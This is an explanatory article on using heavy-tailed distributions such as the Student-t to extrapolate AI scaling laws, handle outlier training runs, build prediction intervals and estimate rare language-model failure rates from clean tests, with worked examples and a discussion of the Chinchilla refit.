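# Heavy-tailed distributions for extrapolating AI scaling laws and estimating rare failure rates

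## What is being forecast and what makes a tail heavy

A heavy-tailed distribution puts a noticeable share of its probability far from the centre, where the normal distribution, or bell curve, puts almost none. Statisticians use such distributions for quantities that take extreme values more often than a normal distribution implies, such as daily changes in share prices. In artificial intelligence, they are relevant to two forecasts that people have to make from very little data. One is how well a model will perform when trained with far more computing power than any model before it. The other is how often a model will fail in a defined, serious way that testers have rarely or never seen.

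Both problems involve using data on ordinary outcomes to answer questions about unusual ones. Two distributions can fit the same few observations about equally well but give probabilities of a large forecast error that differ by a factor of a thousand, so the answer depends heavily on which distribution the forecaster chooses.

### A loss predicted from smaller runs

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Its loss is the average penalty on those predictions, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. Loss falls in a regular way as training grows, and a scaling law is a curve fitted to that fall. With a single resource the usual form is

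L = E + A/x^α

where L is the loss and x is the resource: training compute (the number of arithmetic operations), the number of parameters in the model, or the number of training tokens. E is the floor, the loss that would remain however large x became. A sets the size of the part that more resources can remove, and α, the exponent, sets how fast that part shrinks. The version that Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, call the most popular adds one such term for each resource. The exponent has a handy reading, which Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, spell out: ten times more x multiplies the excess over the floor by 10^−α.

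In an invented example, a developer's largest run reached a loss of 2.50, and the fit gives a floor of 1.70 and an exponent α of 0.15, so the excess over the floor is 0.80. A run with 1,000 times more compute multiplies that excess by 10^−0.45, or about 0.355, which gives a forecast loss of 1.98. If the true exponent is 0.14, the loss will be 2.00. This error of 0.01 in the exponent makes the forecast excess about 2% too small after a tenfold extrapolation and about 7% too small after a thousandfold one. As Zhao and Ren note, uncertainty about the exponent grows with the logarithm of the distance from the data, and uncertainty about the floor adds to it.

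Forecasts like this have worked. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code from runs with up to 10,000 times less compute, and its pass rate on programming problems from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. The main exception was the easiest group of problems, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, a model card from an open scaling study, records a preregistered forecast that was within 0.2% of the true loss and used 300 times less compute than the run it predicted.

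An accurate forecast like that is good evidence about the centre of a forecast but weak evidence about the tails, because we can't learn from one success how often large misses happen. Curves that fit the same data almost equally well can also give very different forecasts. On a synthetic set of runs, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves that both fitted within 1% of the best possible score. At 300 times the training range, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 74.6.

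### A rate estimated from a clean test

Suppose testers run a model 1,000 times and see no failures. They want to estimate the failure rate, which is the probability that one use of the model, drawn from a stated distribution of uses, ends in the defined failure. Dividing failures by tests gives an estimate of zero, which is rarely believable.

If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 tests is (1 − p)^1000. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) works through the case p = 0.005, where this chance is about 0.0067. The same formula gives 0.37 for a rate of one in 1,000, 0.90 for one in 10,000 and 0.999 for one in a million. Seeing no failures is therefore strong evidence against a rate of 0.005, but it hardly helps to choose between one in 10,000 and one in a million. Over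 a billion uses, those two rates would produce on average 100,000 and 1,000 failures.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from this gap between testing and use. A model may behave well in a small trial and then reveal dangerous information somewhere among billions of requests. The paper uses the elicitation probability, which is the probability that one fixed input, sampled once, produces the behaviour in question. The failure rate is the average of these probabilities over the distribution of uses. A failure rate of one in a million could therefore mean that every input has a one-in-a-million chance of failing each time it is sampled, or that one input in a million fails every time.

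The stated distribution of uses also matters, because a rate measured on one kind of traffic may not hold on another. OpenAI describes a test of this on its alignment blog. Its researchers took roughly 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, had five recent models write new final replies, and compared the rates of 19 kinds of bad behaviour in those replies with the rates in real production traffic.

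### The normal and the Student-t

A probability density is a curve whose area over any range gives the probability of landing in that range. The normal density, with centre μ and scale σ, is

f(y) = 1/(σ√(2π)) · exp(−(y − μ)²/(2σ²))

The Student-t distribution has a third parameter, ν, the degrees of freedom. Its density, in the form that Distribution Explorer's *Student-t distribution* gives, is

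f(y) = Γ((ν+1)/2) / (Γ(ν/2) · √(πνσ²)) · (1 + (y − μ)²/(νσ²))^(−(ν+1)/2)

Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial, and everything before the last bracket only makes the total area one. The last bracket makes the curve's shape differ from the normal's. If z is the distance from the centre in scale units, then far out the normal density falls like exp(−z²/2), while the Student-t density falls like z^−(ν+1) and the probability beyond z falls like z^−ν. With ν = 2, doubling the distance there cuts the remaining probability to about a quarter. For the normal, going from 5 to 10 scale units cuts it by a factor of more than 10^16.

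A tail is heavy when it falls more slowly than any exponential. The Student-t distribution has heavy tails at every finite value of ν, its degrees of freedom. It is the Cauchy distribution at ν = 1 and approaches the normal as ν grows. At ν = 100, it hardly differs from a normal at the distances from the center that most people care about.

These are the probabilities of landing further from the centre than 2, 3 and 5 scale units, counting both sides:

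| Distribution | Beyond 2 | Beyond 3 | Beyond 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.046 | 0.0027 | 0.00000057 |
| Student-t, ν = 10 | 0.073 | 0.013 | 0.0005 |
| Student-t, ν = 2 | 0.18 | 0.095 | 0.038 |
| Cauchy (ν = 1) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

In the last two rows, the probability of falling beyond k scale units is 1 − k/√(2 + k²) for ν = 2 and 1 − (2/π)·arctan(k) for the Cauchy. The largest entry is between six and seven times the smallest at 2 scale units, and about 220,000 times the smallest at 5.

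Ordinary checks of fit therefore miss the difference. In *Watch your tail!*, Downey (2019) fits a normal distribution to daily changes in the S&P 500 share index, and the fit looks pretty good on a plot of cumulative probabilities. Only a plot with both axes logarithmic, which stretches out the tail, clearly shows that moves of more than three percentage points happen much more often than the normal distribution predicts. So Downey advises anyone who sees a "six sigma" event, one six standard deviations from the mean, to doubt the normal model before concluding that the event was a rare piece of luck.

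The scale σ sets the width of the centre, and ν sets how heavy the tails are. The scale is not the standard deviation. For ν above 2 the variance is σ²·ν/(ν − 2), so at ν = 3 the standard deviation is 1.73 times the scale. At ν = 2 the variance is infinite, and the Cauchy (ν = 1) has no mean at all. The table holds the scale fixed, which slightly exaggerates the Cauchy's tail because its centre is also wider, with half its probability within 1 scale unit, against 0.67 for the normal. A Cauchy shrunk until its middle half matches the normal's still puts 0.085 of its probability beyond 5 of the normal's scale units, so nearly all of the excess over the normal comes from ν.

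A more intuitive way to get a Student-t is to mix normals of different widths. We draw a variance at random, then draw the observation from a normal with that variance. If the variance is σ²ν/W, where W is a sum of ν squared standard normal draws, the result is exactly a Student-t with ν degrees of freedom. The chance of drawing a standard deviation above 5σ is about 4% at ν = 2 and about two in a million at ν = 10. As ν grows, W/ν approaches 1, so the variance approaches σ² and the Student-t approaches a normal.

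A cruder mixture, with 95% of observations from a normal with standard deviation 1 and 5% from a normal with standard deviation 5, shows the same effect. The probability of landing beyond 5 in either direction is 0.016, about 28,000 times the probability under the first normal alone. Heavy tails in this sense represent uncertainty about the width of the distribution. A developer with eight training runs has this uncertainty even if the errors are normal, which is why the standard prediction interval uses a Student-t distribution.

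### Three places for a heavy tail

A Bayesian forecast involves several distributions, so advice to use a heavier tail is incomplete without the name of the distribution that should have it. The prior is the distribution over an unknown quantity before the data arrive. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data as a function of the unknown quantity, such as (1 − p)^1000 in the earlier example. Multiplying the two and rescaling the result to total one gives the posterior, which is the distribution over the unknown quantity given the data. Averaging the probability of each possible future observation over the posterior gives the predictive distribution.

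*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) has an example that covers all of these. Engineers stage a rare traffic encounter 1,000 times, and three sensor channels miss the intruding vehicle 0, 1 and 2 times respectively. The prior is uniform over miss rates between 0 and 1. After f misses in n trials, the posterior is a beta distribution with shape parameters f + 1 and n − f + 1, and mean (f + 1)/(n + 2). The means for the three channels are roughly 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003. Each mean is also the predictive probability that the channel misses on the next trial.

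A heavy tail can be in the error model, the prior on a parameter, or the predictive distribution. The error model is the part of the likelihood that describes how far observations scatter around the curve. *Resistant*, a chapter on regression with outliers, presents Student-t errors as a popular replacement for normal ones, because a few outliers can shift the whole fit under a normal likelihood. For priors, the tutorial *Robust Bayesian Regression* puts a Student-t with ν = 3 on each regression coefficient so that large values stay possible. The predictive distribution directly sets the forecast probability of a surprise. It may inherit a heavy tail from the error model or the prior, or have one because the scale of normal errors is uncertain.

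A heavy-tailed prior and a heavy-tailed error have opposite effects when an observation is far from what the prior predicts. Suppose that the prior for some quantity is centred at 0, a single observation is 10, and both the prior and the error have scale 1. If both are normal, the posterior mean is 5, a value that is improbable given either the prior or the observation alone. With a Cauchy prior and normal error, the posterior mean is about 9.8, close to the observation. With a normal prior and Cauchy error, it is about 0.2, because the observation is treated as an outlier. If both are Cauchy, the posterior has two peaks, one near 0 and one near 10.

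Failure counts lack one of the three places where a heavy tail can enter, the residual error. Each test either fails or does not, so there is no residual (the gap between an observed value and a fitted curve) to model with a Student-t distribution. If the tests are independent, the failure rate fully determines the likelihood, and a heavier tail can enter only through the prior, which then affects the predictive distribution of future failures.

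### Misses on two sides, and rates near zero

A loss forecast can miss in either direction. The developer may have paid for a training run that produced a worse model than expected, or the loss may come in below the forecast and the model may be more capable than anyone had planned for. A Student-t distribution centred on the forecast gives equal probability to misses of the same size in either direction, which may or may not be appropriate. In Downey's share data, the left tail was heavier than the right, so the fitted Student-t matched the crashes but overstated the probability of large gains.

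This kind of loss is never negative, but a Cauchy distribution centred on 1.98 with a scale of 0.05 gives a probability of 0.8% to values below zero. A normal distribution with the same centre and scale gives them a negligible probability.

For rare failure rates, the useful comparisons are multiples. Estimating one in a million when the true rate is one in 100,000 is an error of only 0.000009, but it understates the number of failures tenfold. For this reason, Parulekar and Liu (2026) want a score that treats equal relative errors about equally across the range they study in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, from 10^−5 down to 10^−9. OpenAI's researchers also state the error of their forecasts as a multiple, 1.5×, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

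Equal steps on a logarithmic scale represent equal multiples. The logit of a rate p, ln(p/(1 − p)), is nearly the same as ln p when p is small. It maps the interval from 0 to 1 onto the whole number line, so a normal or Student-t distribution on the logit scale puts no probability on rates above 1. An estimate of exactly zero has no finite value on either scale. Parulekar and Liu designed their score partly to stay finite when an estimator returns zero. OpenAI had the same problem when extrapolating the logarithm of GPT-4's pass rate, and restricted the fit to problems that every model solved at least once.

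The change of scale also shows how much the uniform prior assumes. It gives a probability of only one in 10,000 to all rates below one in 10,000. For many severe failures, that is a strong and strange assumption, even though the prior seems to express ignorance.

On the log scale, the tail towards zero represents the possibility that the failure practically never happens. Tests with no failures cannot shrink this tail, because that result is almost equally likely under all very low rates. They do shrink the tail towards high rates, because at a rate of 0.1 the chance of 1,000 tests with no failures is about 10^−46. Rates that high therefore have almost no posterior probability, however heavy the prior's tail was.

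Failure rates that testing has made unlikely but not ruled out can still account for most of the expected harm. Suppose that, after testing, an analyst assigns 99% probability to a failure rate of one in a million and 1% to a rate of one in 1,000. The higher rate then accounts for 91% of the expected failures. Changing the lower rate to one in a billion would reduce expected failures by only 9%, while doubling the probability of the higher rate to 2% would nearly double them.

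## Fitting a scaling law when some training runs are outliers

Researchers usually fit a scaling law to runs that repeat one training recipe at increasing sizes. Occasionally a run falls far from the trend of the others, perhaps because its training became unstable or it had far too little data for its size. The error model determines how far such a run moves the fitted curve, and extrapolation can enlarge the shift.

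### How hard one run pulls

Fitting a scaling law means choosing the parameters that minimize the total penalty on the residuals. Each run pulls the curve towards itself with a strength equal to the slope of its penalty, and these pulls balance at the best fit.

With normal errors the penalty is r²/(2σ²), where r is the residual and σ the scale. The pull is r/σ², which grows without limit. The Huber loss is r²/2 up to a threshold δ and δ(|r| − δ/2) beyond it, so its pull grows until the residual reaches δ and then stays constant. With Student-t errors the pull is

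(ν+1)r/(νσ² + r²)

which rises until r = σ√ν and then falls back towards zero.

In this example, ten runs of the same size have residuals measured in log loss, so 0.01 is a difference of about 1% in the loss. Nine of the residuals are −0.008, −0.005, −0.003, −0.001, 0, 0.001, 0.003, 0.005 and 0.008, which are symmetric around zero. The tenth run is an outlier with a higher loss. The table shows how far it moves the fitted level, using δ = 0.001 for the Huber loss, and ν = 3 and σ = 0.005 for the Student-t.

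| Outlier's log residual | Squared error | Huber | Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0010 | 0.0005 | 0.0008 |
| 0.05 | 0.0050 | 0.0005 | 0.0003 |
| 0.50 | 0.0500 | 0.0005 | 0.00003 |

Under squared error, an outlier moves the fit by a tenth of its distance, however far away it is. Under the Huber loss, a run that is 1% too high moves the fit as much as one that is 65% too high. Under the Student-t, the nearest outlier moves the fit more than it does under the Huber loss, and the farthest hardly moves it at all. The nearest outlier is only two scale units away, so it could easily be ordinary scatter.

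When an outlier's pull fades with distance, the likelihood can have more than one peak. In the last row, the Student-t likelihood has a second, far lower peak at about 0.499, right beside the outlier, and an optimiser that starts there will stay there. The other two penalties have only one solution in this example.

A run's effect on each fitted parameter is the product of two factors: the influence of its residual and the sensitivity of the curve to that parameter at that run. The Huber loss caps only the first factor, so a run at the smallest or largest scale can still have a large effect on the fit, particularly if few other runs are nearby.

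### The density behind the Huber loss

People often describe the Huber loss as a way to avoid choosing an error distribution, but it implies one. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, write it out as

p(x) = exp(−Huber(x)) / Z, where Z = √(2π)·(2Φ(δ) − 1) + 2·exp(−δ²/2)/δ

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and Z makes the total area under the density one. An added scale parameter stretches the whole curve. Minimising the Huber loss is the same as maximising the likelihood under this density with the scale held at one. The density has a normal shape in the centre and falls like exp(−δ|x|) beyond δ. This decay is exactly exponential, which is just too fast for the tail to count as heavy.

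The usual threshold for scaling laws is 0.001 on log residuals, or about 0.1% of the loss. It comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022), which introduced DeepMind's Chinchilla model. The paper reports that larger thresholds made the curve follow the small runs too closely and predict held-out larger runs poorly, while smaller thresholds did not change the predictions.

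The second finding makes sense given the size of ordinary residuals. Besiroglu and colleagues report a log-likelihood of 879.77 for their best fit to 240 of the Chinchilla runs, which implies an average absolute log residual of about 0.0047. If the residuals have exponential tails, about four in five runs would lie beyond a threshold of 0.001 and pull equally hard on the fit. The fit is therefore close to minimising the total absolute error, and a smaller threshold can only bring it slightly closer.

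Least absolute error resists outliers well, but if the scatter is normal, it is about 64% as efficient as least squares. That is like using least squares after throwing away about a third of the runs.

The implied density is also a poor guide to how often outliers occur, even when the loss function protects the curve from them. With an average absolute residual of 0.0047, it puts the probability of a loss at least 20% away from the curve at roughly one in 10^17. A Student-t with ν = 2 and a scale of 0.0047 puts it at about 7 in 10,000.

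### The Chinchilla replication

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the loss as L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues, at the research group Epoch AI, did not have the original data, so they recovered 245 runs from the positions and colours of the points in a figure from Hoffmann and colleagues' paper. The colour scale limited the precision of each loss to about 0.01.

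The main refit excludes five outlier runs, which had fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter. Some losses in that range were up to 70% higher than those of models with similar compute. An appendix repeats the fit with the five runs included, using the same Huber loss with a threshold of 0.001.

| Parameter | Published fit | Refit, 240 runs | Refit, 245 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 (0.03) | 1.89 (0.044) |
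| A | 406.4 | 482.0 (124.6) | 463.3 (145.0) |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) | 0.345 (0.018) |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 (1,293) | 12,530 (61,650) |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) | 0.452 (0.054) |

The outliers hardly change α, the exponent for model size, but they raise β from 0.366 to 0.452 and multiply B by six. All five outliers are runs that were short of data, so they mainly affect the data term of the curve. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the three columns give predicted losses of 1.92, 1.97 and 2.01. Five runs out of 245 move this forecast by about 2%, four times the typical residual, even though their influence is capped.

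The gap between the published fit and the refits had a different cause. The published paper gave a confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent β/(α+β), which determines how fast the best model size grows with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated it at 0.513, with a standard error of 0.018. Their 80% interval was about 50 times as wide as the published one. They calculated that an interval as narrow as the published one would have required about 600,000 training runs, while Hoffmann's team probably had fewer than 500.

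One of the original paper's lead authors later explained that the team had averaged the Huber losses over the runs instead of adding them. Averaging does not move the minimum, but it divides every improvement by the number of runs, and optimisers stop when improvements become too small. The losses were already tiny, since a log residual of 0.005 contributes only 0.0000045 to the Huber loss at this threshold. The optimiser therefore stopped before it reached the minimum, both in the original fit and in the bootstrap, which refits the curve to resampled runs to measure its uncertainty. The parameters barely moved from their starting values, so the refits agreed with each other and the interval looked very precise.

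Rounding made the published curve fit even worse. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 raises the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Using the unrounded values removes most of the visible misfit, but the refit is still better by about 42 units of log-likelihood.

The 2024 refit agrees with the paper's other two methods and with the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter that DeepMind used for Chinchilla. The episode is still a good reason to distrust a narrow interval from a fit that nobody has checked for convergence.

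### Fitting practice in 2026

According to Mlodozeniec and Frei, 0.001 is still the most common threshold on log residuals. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) compares thresholds from 0.01 down to 0.000001 and keeps 0.001 because it fits best. It also excludes runs that ended before their loss levelled off, because those runs made the fit unstable.

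Other papers use the Huber loss with thresholds that imply a quite different error model. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) sets δ at 0.1, so a run must be about 10% off the curve before the cap applies. A separate trimming rule then removes outliers, and it flagged 14 runs, all of models with 14 or 30 million parameters. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) sets δ from the median absolute deviation of the observed losses. The spread of the losses is normally much larger than their scatter around the curve, so the result should be close to least squares.

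The Huber loss limits an outlier's influence on the fit to that of an ordinary run but doesn't remove it, as the five Chinchilla outliers showed. *Theoretical Foundations of Scaling Law in Familial Models* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the 0.001 threshold and overstates its effect by saying that it effectively ignores runs with loss spikes.

The choice of error model seems to matter less than some other choices, though the evidence is thin. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) refitted three collections of runs with squared error, absolute error and two versions of the Huber loss. The curves differed less than when other parts of the procedure were changed, such as the models' learning rates. They still implied a wide range of optimal model sizes for the same compute, and no loss function gave consistently larger or smaller sizes. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses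 with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), a Huber fit had an average held-out error of 9.0 × 10⁻⁵ on one test, against 10.6 × 10⁻⁵ for a squared-error fit, and 9.8 × 10⁻⁵ against 9.9 × 10⁻⁵ on another. The two fits also used different optimisers, and the held-out error was itself measured with a Huber loss, so the error model may not explain even this small advantage.

Researchers have given optimisation more attention since the Chinchilla replication. The standard method runs L-BFGS, an algorithm that follows the slope downhill, from a grid of starting points. Mlodozeniec and Frei found that it still ended between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible fitting loss on four published ladders. *Skaling* (2026) attributes such failures to a very flat landscape, where optimisers stop too soon, especially if they estimate slopes from small differences instead of computing them exactly. In that paper,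 exact slopes combined with basin-hopping, which jumps to new starting points between descents, worked as well as CMA-ES, a search method that needs no slopes. In *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025), basin-hopping reached a low fitting loss with far fewer descents than random restarts. Even with better optimisation, curves that fit the data almost equally well can still diverge at larger scales.

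### Can the data choose ν?

A Student-t fit needs a value for ν, which can be estimated along with the other parameters. In *Robust Regression with Student's T*, Ng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how well ν can be estimated, using simulated linear regressions for which they knew its true value. They varied the number of coefficients from 1 to 80 and ran 500 simulations for each setting. They compared an adjusted profile likelihood, which corrects for also estimating the coefficients and scale from the same data, with maximum likelihood and two Bayesian variants.

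Maximum likelihood estimated ν with a typical (root mean square) error of about 0.34 when the true ν was 2, using 300 observations and up to 20 coefficients. The error was about 0.54 for a true ν of 5 with 2,500 observations, and about 1.5 for a true ν of 10 even with 4,500. Ng and colleagues chose these large samples because smaller ones caused numerical problems.

Estimating ν was harder with more coefficients. With 300 observations and 60 coefficients, maximum likelihood gave an average estimate of 0.6 when the true ν was 2. Its error was 1.45, compared with 0.58 for the adjusted method. With 100 observations and a true ν of 2, the optimisation failed in about 3% of simulations with 40 coefficients and 67% with 60. Even among the fits that appeared to succeed, the adjusted estimate was above 10 in 26% of those with 40 coefficients and 18% of those with 60.

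The instability arises partly because Student-t distributions with large ν are all nearly normal, so the likelihood barely changes between them. Ng and colleagues use a check from earlier work, in which they fit a normal model, divide each residual by the estimated scale to get z, and add up (z² − 1)². If the total is below 2n for n observations, there may be no finite estimate of ν, because the likelihood can keep increasing as ν grows and the distribution approaches the normal.

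Estimating the coefficients accurately takes much less information than estimating ν. One simulation was based on a classic industrial dataset, with 21 observations, four coefficients and a true ν of 2. Fixing ν at 3 gave the most accurate coefficients, and fixing it at its true value was almost as accurate. Using estimated values of ν worked about as well. Huber regression did slightly better than the adjusted estimate of ν, whether its threshold was 1 or 1.345 times the residual scale or was chosen from the data. When the errors were normal, least squares was most accurate, and the adjusted estimate came closer to it than Huber regression with a threshold chosen from the data.

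Which method did better depended on the test. With 100 observations and three coefficients, Ng and colleagues replaced 10% to 30% of the normal errors with draws from a normal distribution three times as wide. Estimating ν then beat both least squares and the data-driven Huber fit. In a harder test with 300 observations and 80 coefficients, they set 30% of the responses to 5 or −5. Estimating ν was then no better than least squares, and the data-driven Huber fit did better.

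### A ladder of thirty runs

Of the papers Li and colleagues surveyed that reported how many points they fitted, most used fewer than 50. Fitting five parameters to 30 runs gives about the same ratio of data points to parameters as the 21-observation example, which suggests that a fixed, small ν can produce a reasonable curve. This comparison is only a guide, because scaling laws are not linear.

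Thirty runs are too few to estimate ν well. With ν = 3, an average of 1.7 of the 30 residuals would lie more than three scale units from zero. The average would be 0.4 with ν = 10 and 0.08 with normal errors, so the estimate may depend on one or two outliers. If the error of 0.54 at 2,500 observations scaled with the inverse square root of the sample size, it would be about 5 at 30 runs, as large as the true value of ν.

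A sensible approach for a ladder of this size is to fix ν at 3 or 4, fit the curve, and then refit it with normal errors. If the two forecasts agree, the choice of error distribution hardly matters. If they differ, one can usually find the few runs responsible and check their training records. Repeating a suspicious run with a new random seed is much more informative than estimating ν more precisely. The value of ν for the forecast's tails should come from records of past forecast errors, where they exist.

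A Student-t fit may discount the largest run as an outlier when it is the first sign that the curve bends. Outliers among the smallest models, such as those in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, are safer to discount because the forecast is for larger models.

### The next run may be an outlier

A robust fit is meant to describe ordinary runs, so it gives outliers less weight. The scatter of the ordinary runs alone therefore understates the uncertainty about the next large run, which could also be an outlier.

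*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied 50 training runs, with ten random seeds at each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Two runs, both at the largest size, were outliers in accuracy, and they were the only runs with spikes in their training loss. If outliers were equally likely in all 50 runs, the chance of both being at the largest size would be about 4%. This hints that small runs may understate the risk of outliers in large ones, but two cases are too few to establish it.

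Suppose a forecaster's interval covers 95% of ordinary runs. If 4% of all runs are outliers that fall outside it, as in the full set of 50, the interval covers about 91% of all runs. If 20% are outliers, as at the largest size, it covers 76%. The extra misses are also likely to be large and mostly above the interval, since an unstable run usually ends with a higher loss.

How much of this risk belongs in the forecast depends on why the outliers occurred. The five Chinchilla outliers had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, so they are weak evidence about a planned run with 20. Loss spikes at the largest size tested are much more relevant, and a forecaster who removes such runs from the fit should still account for the chance of another spike when calculating the forecast interval.

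## Turning the fit into a prediction interval and choosing the degrees of freedom

A fitted curve gives a single forecast for the next run. A prediction interval adds a range that should contain the actual loss with a stated probability, and its limits at 99% or 99.9% depend on the tails of the predictive distribution. Those tails can be heavy because a handful of runs gives only a rough estimate of the scatter, and because the scatter leaves out whatever will make the large run differ from all the small ones. A short calculation gives the effect of the small sample, but the effect of the omitted errors has to be estimated from how far past forecasts missed.

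### A straight line with unknown scatter

If the floor E is known, a scaling law with one resource is a straight line on logarithmic scales. Let y be log10 of the excess loss, L − E, and let x now stand for log10 of the compute. The model is

y = a + bx + e

where the slope b is −α and the error e is normal with mean zero and unknown variance σ². Least squares on n runs gives a forecast ŷ at a new point x*. The residuals give an estimate of the variance,

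s² = (sum of squared residuals)/(n − p)

where p is the number of fitted parameters, here two. If σ were known, the forecast error would be normal with variance hσ², where

h = 1 + 1/n + (x* − x̄)²/S

Here x̄ is the mean of the runs' x values, and S is the sum of their squared distances from that mean. The 1 accounts for the new run's own scatter, 1/n for uncertainty about the line's height, and the last term for uncertainty about its slope. The last term grows with the square of the new run's distance from x̄.

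Because σ is unknown, a Bayesian forecaster averages over its possible values. The usual prior is flat in a, b and log σ. Writing ν for n − p, the posterior density of σ² is then proportional to

(σ²)^−(ν/2 + 1) · exp(−νs²/(2σ²))

For a miss of size d, the normal density with variance hσ² is proportional to (σ²)^−1/2 · exp(−d²/(2hσ²)). The product of the two is

(σ²)^−((ν+1)/2 + 1) · exp(−(νs² + d²/h)/(2σ²))

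and integrating this over σ² leaves something proportional to

(1 + d²/(νhs²))^−(ν+1)/2

This is a Student-t density with n − p degrees of freedom and scale √h. As before, the Student-t comes from mixing normals of different widths, but here the residuals determine how the widths are distributed. Non-Bayesian textbooks derive the same interval differently.

### Six runs and a thousandfold extrapolation

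Suppose a developer has six runs, at log10 compute of 18, 18.5, 19, 19.5, 20 and 20.5, and wants a forecast at 23.5. That is 1,000 times the compute of the largest run. The mean of the six values is 19.25 and S is 4.375. The target lies 4.25 from the mean, so

h = 1 + 0.167 + 4.129 = 5.295

The predictive standard error, which is the scale of the Student-t, is √h = 2.30 times the residual scatter s. With six runs and two fitted parameters, the degrees of freedom ν are 4. Uncertainty about the slope accounts for 78% of h. For a forecast only ten times beyond the largest run, the standard error would be 1.52 times s.

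The earlier invented example, with a floor of 1.70 and a forecast of 1.98, fits this ladder. If s is 0.005, or about 1.2% of the excess loss, the predictive standard error is 0.0115 on the log10 scale, and the intervals are as follows.

| Probability inside | Normal multiplier | Student-t multiplier, ν = 4 | Loss, normal | Loss, Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.96 | 2.78 | 1.969 to 1.999 | 1.964 to 2.006 |
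| 99% | 2.58 | 4.60 | 1.965 to 2.004 | 1.951 to 2.021 |
| 99.9% | 3.29 | 8.61 | 1.960 to 2.010 | 1.926 to 2.057 |

With ν = 4, the 95% Student-t interval is about 40% wider than the normal one, and the 99.9% interval is more than two and a half times as wide. The probability of a miss beyond k standard errors is 1 − u(3 − u²)/2, where u = k/√(4 + k²). At k = 5 this is 0.0075, about 13,000 times the normal distribution's 0.0000006.

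The training errors in this example are normal, so the heavy tail comes entirely from estimating σ. With ν = 4, there is a 9% chance that s is less than half the true σ. When that happens, a miss of five estimated standard errors is less than two and a half true standard errors.

More runs narrow the prediction interval, especially at high confidence levels. Twelve runs evenly spaced over the same range would reduce √h to 1.88 and raise ν to 10, which would shrink the 95% interval by about a third and the 99.9% interval by more than half. For a ladder of 30 runs and five fitted parameters, ν is 25, and the multipliers are 2.06 at 95% and 3.73 at 99.9%. With that many runs, uncertainty about the scatter is hardly a reason to avoid the normal distribution.

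The calculation assumes that the line is straight and the floor is known, as does the 90% band that Zhao and Ren plot for a similar extrapolation. Estimating the floor from the six runs would lower ν to 3 and raise the 99.9% multiplier to 12.9. It would also increase the standard error, because the data can't easily separate a higher floor from a steeper slope. The model would no longer be linear in its parameters, so the Student-t would be only an approximation. The Student-t also describes the logarithm of the excess loss, not the loss itself. Its quantiles convert directly to losses, but the mean on the original scale is infinite, which matters for decisions based on expected cost.

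Some researchers refit the curve to resampled runs and report the spread of the forecasts. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) warns that the resulting interval is too narrow for a new run, because it measures the spread of the fitted curve and omits the scatter of a new observation around it. In the six-run example, this omission would make the standard error 10% too small at the target and 41% too small at the largest run, where uncertainty in the slope contributes less to the error.

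### Errors that the residuals do not contain

The runs on a ladder usually share their code, their data and the people who tuned them. The large run may need different hardware, a new mix of data or a retuned learning rate, and the residuals contain no information about the effects of those changes. Systematic errors in experiments pose a similar problem, because they affect every reading from one apparatus and do not shrink with more readings. Different laboratories often measure the same quantity, so comparing their results shows how large the errors missing from the stated uncertainties tend to be.

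The largest such study, *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2018), covers about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, nuclear physics, particle physics and comparisons between laboratories, with at least five measurements of each quantity. For every pair of measurements of the same quantity, Bailey divided the difference by the combined stated uncertainty, √(u₁² + u₂²), and fitted a Student-t to the results in each field. A fitted scale near 1 means the stated uncertainties were about the right size for the centre of the distribution.

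| Field | ν | Scale | Beyond 3 | Beyond 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory comparisons | 1.64 | 1.62 | 23% | 12% |
| Nuclear physics | 1.99 | 0.90 | 8.2% | 3.3% |
| Particle physics | 2.75 | 1.05 | 7.5% | 2.4% |
| Medicine | 3.30 | 1.18 | 7.4% | 2.0% |
| Normal | ∞ | 1 | 0.27% | 0.00006% |

In three of the four fields, researchers judged the ordinary size of their errors fairly well but still produced far too many large disagreements. Old data do not explain this, since dropping results from before 2000 left most of the tails as heavy as before. A wider normal distribution would not fit either. It would need a scale of 3.2 to put 12% of the laboratory comparisons beyond 5, and it would then put 76% beyond 1 and 0.2% beyond 10, compared with the observed 58% and 4.2%.

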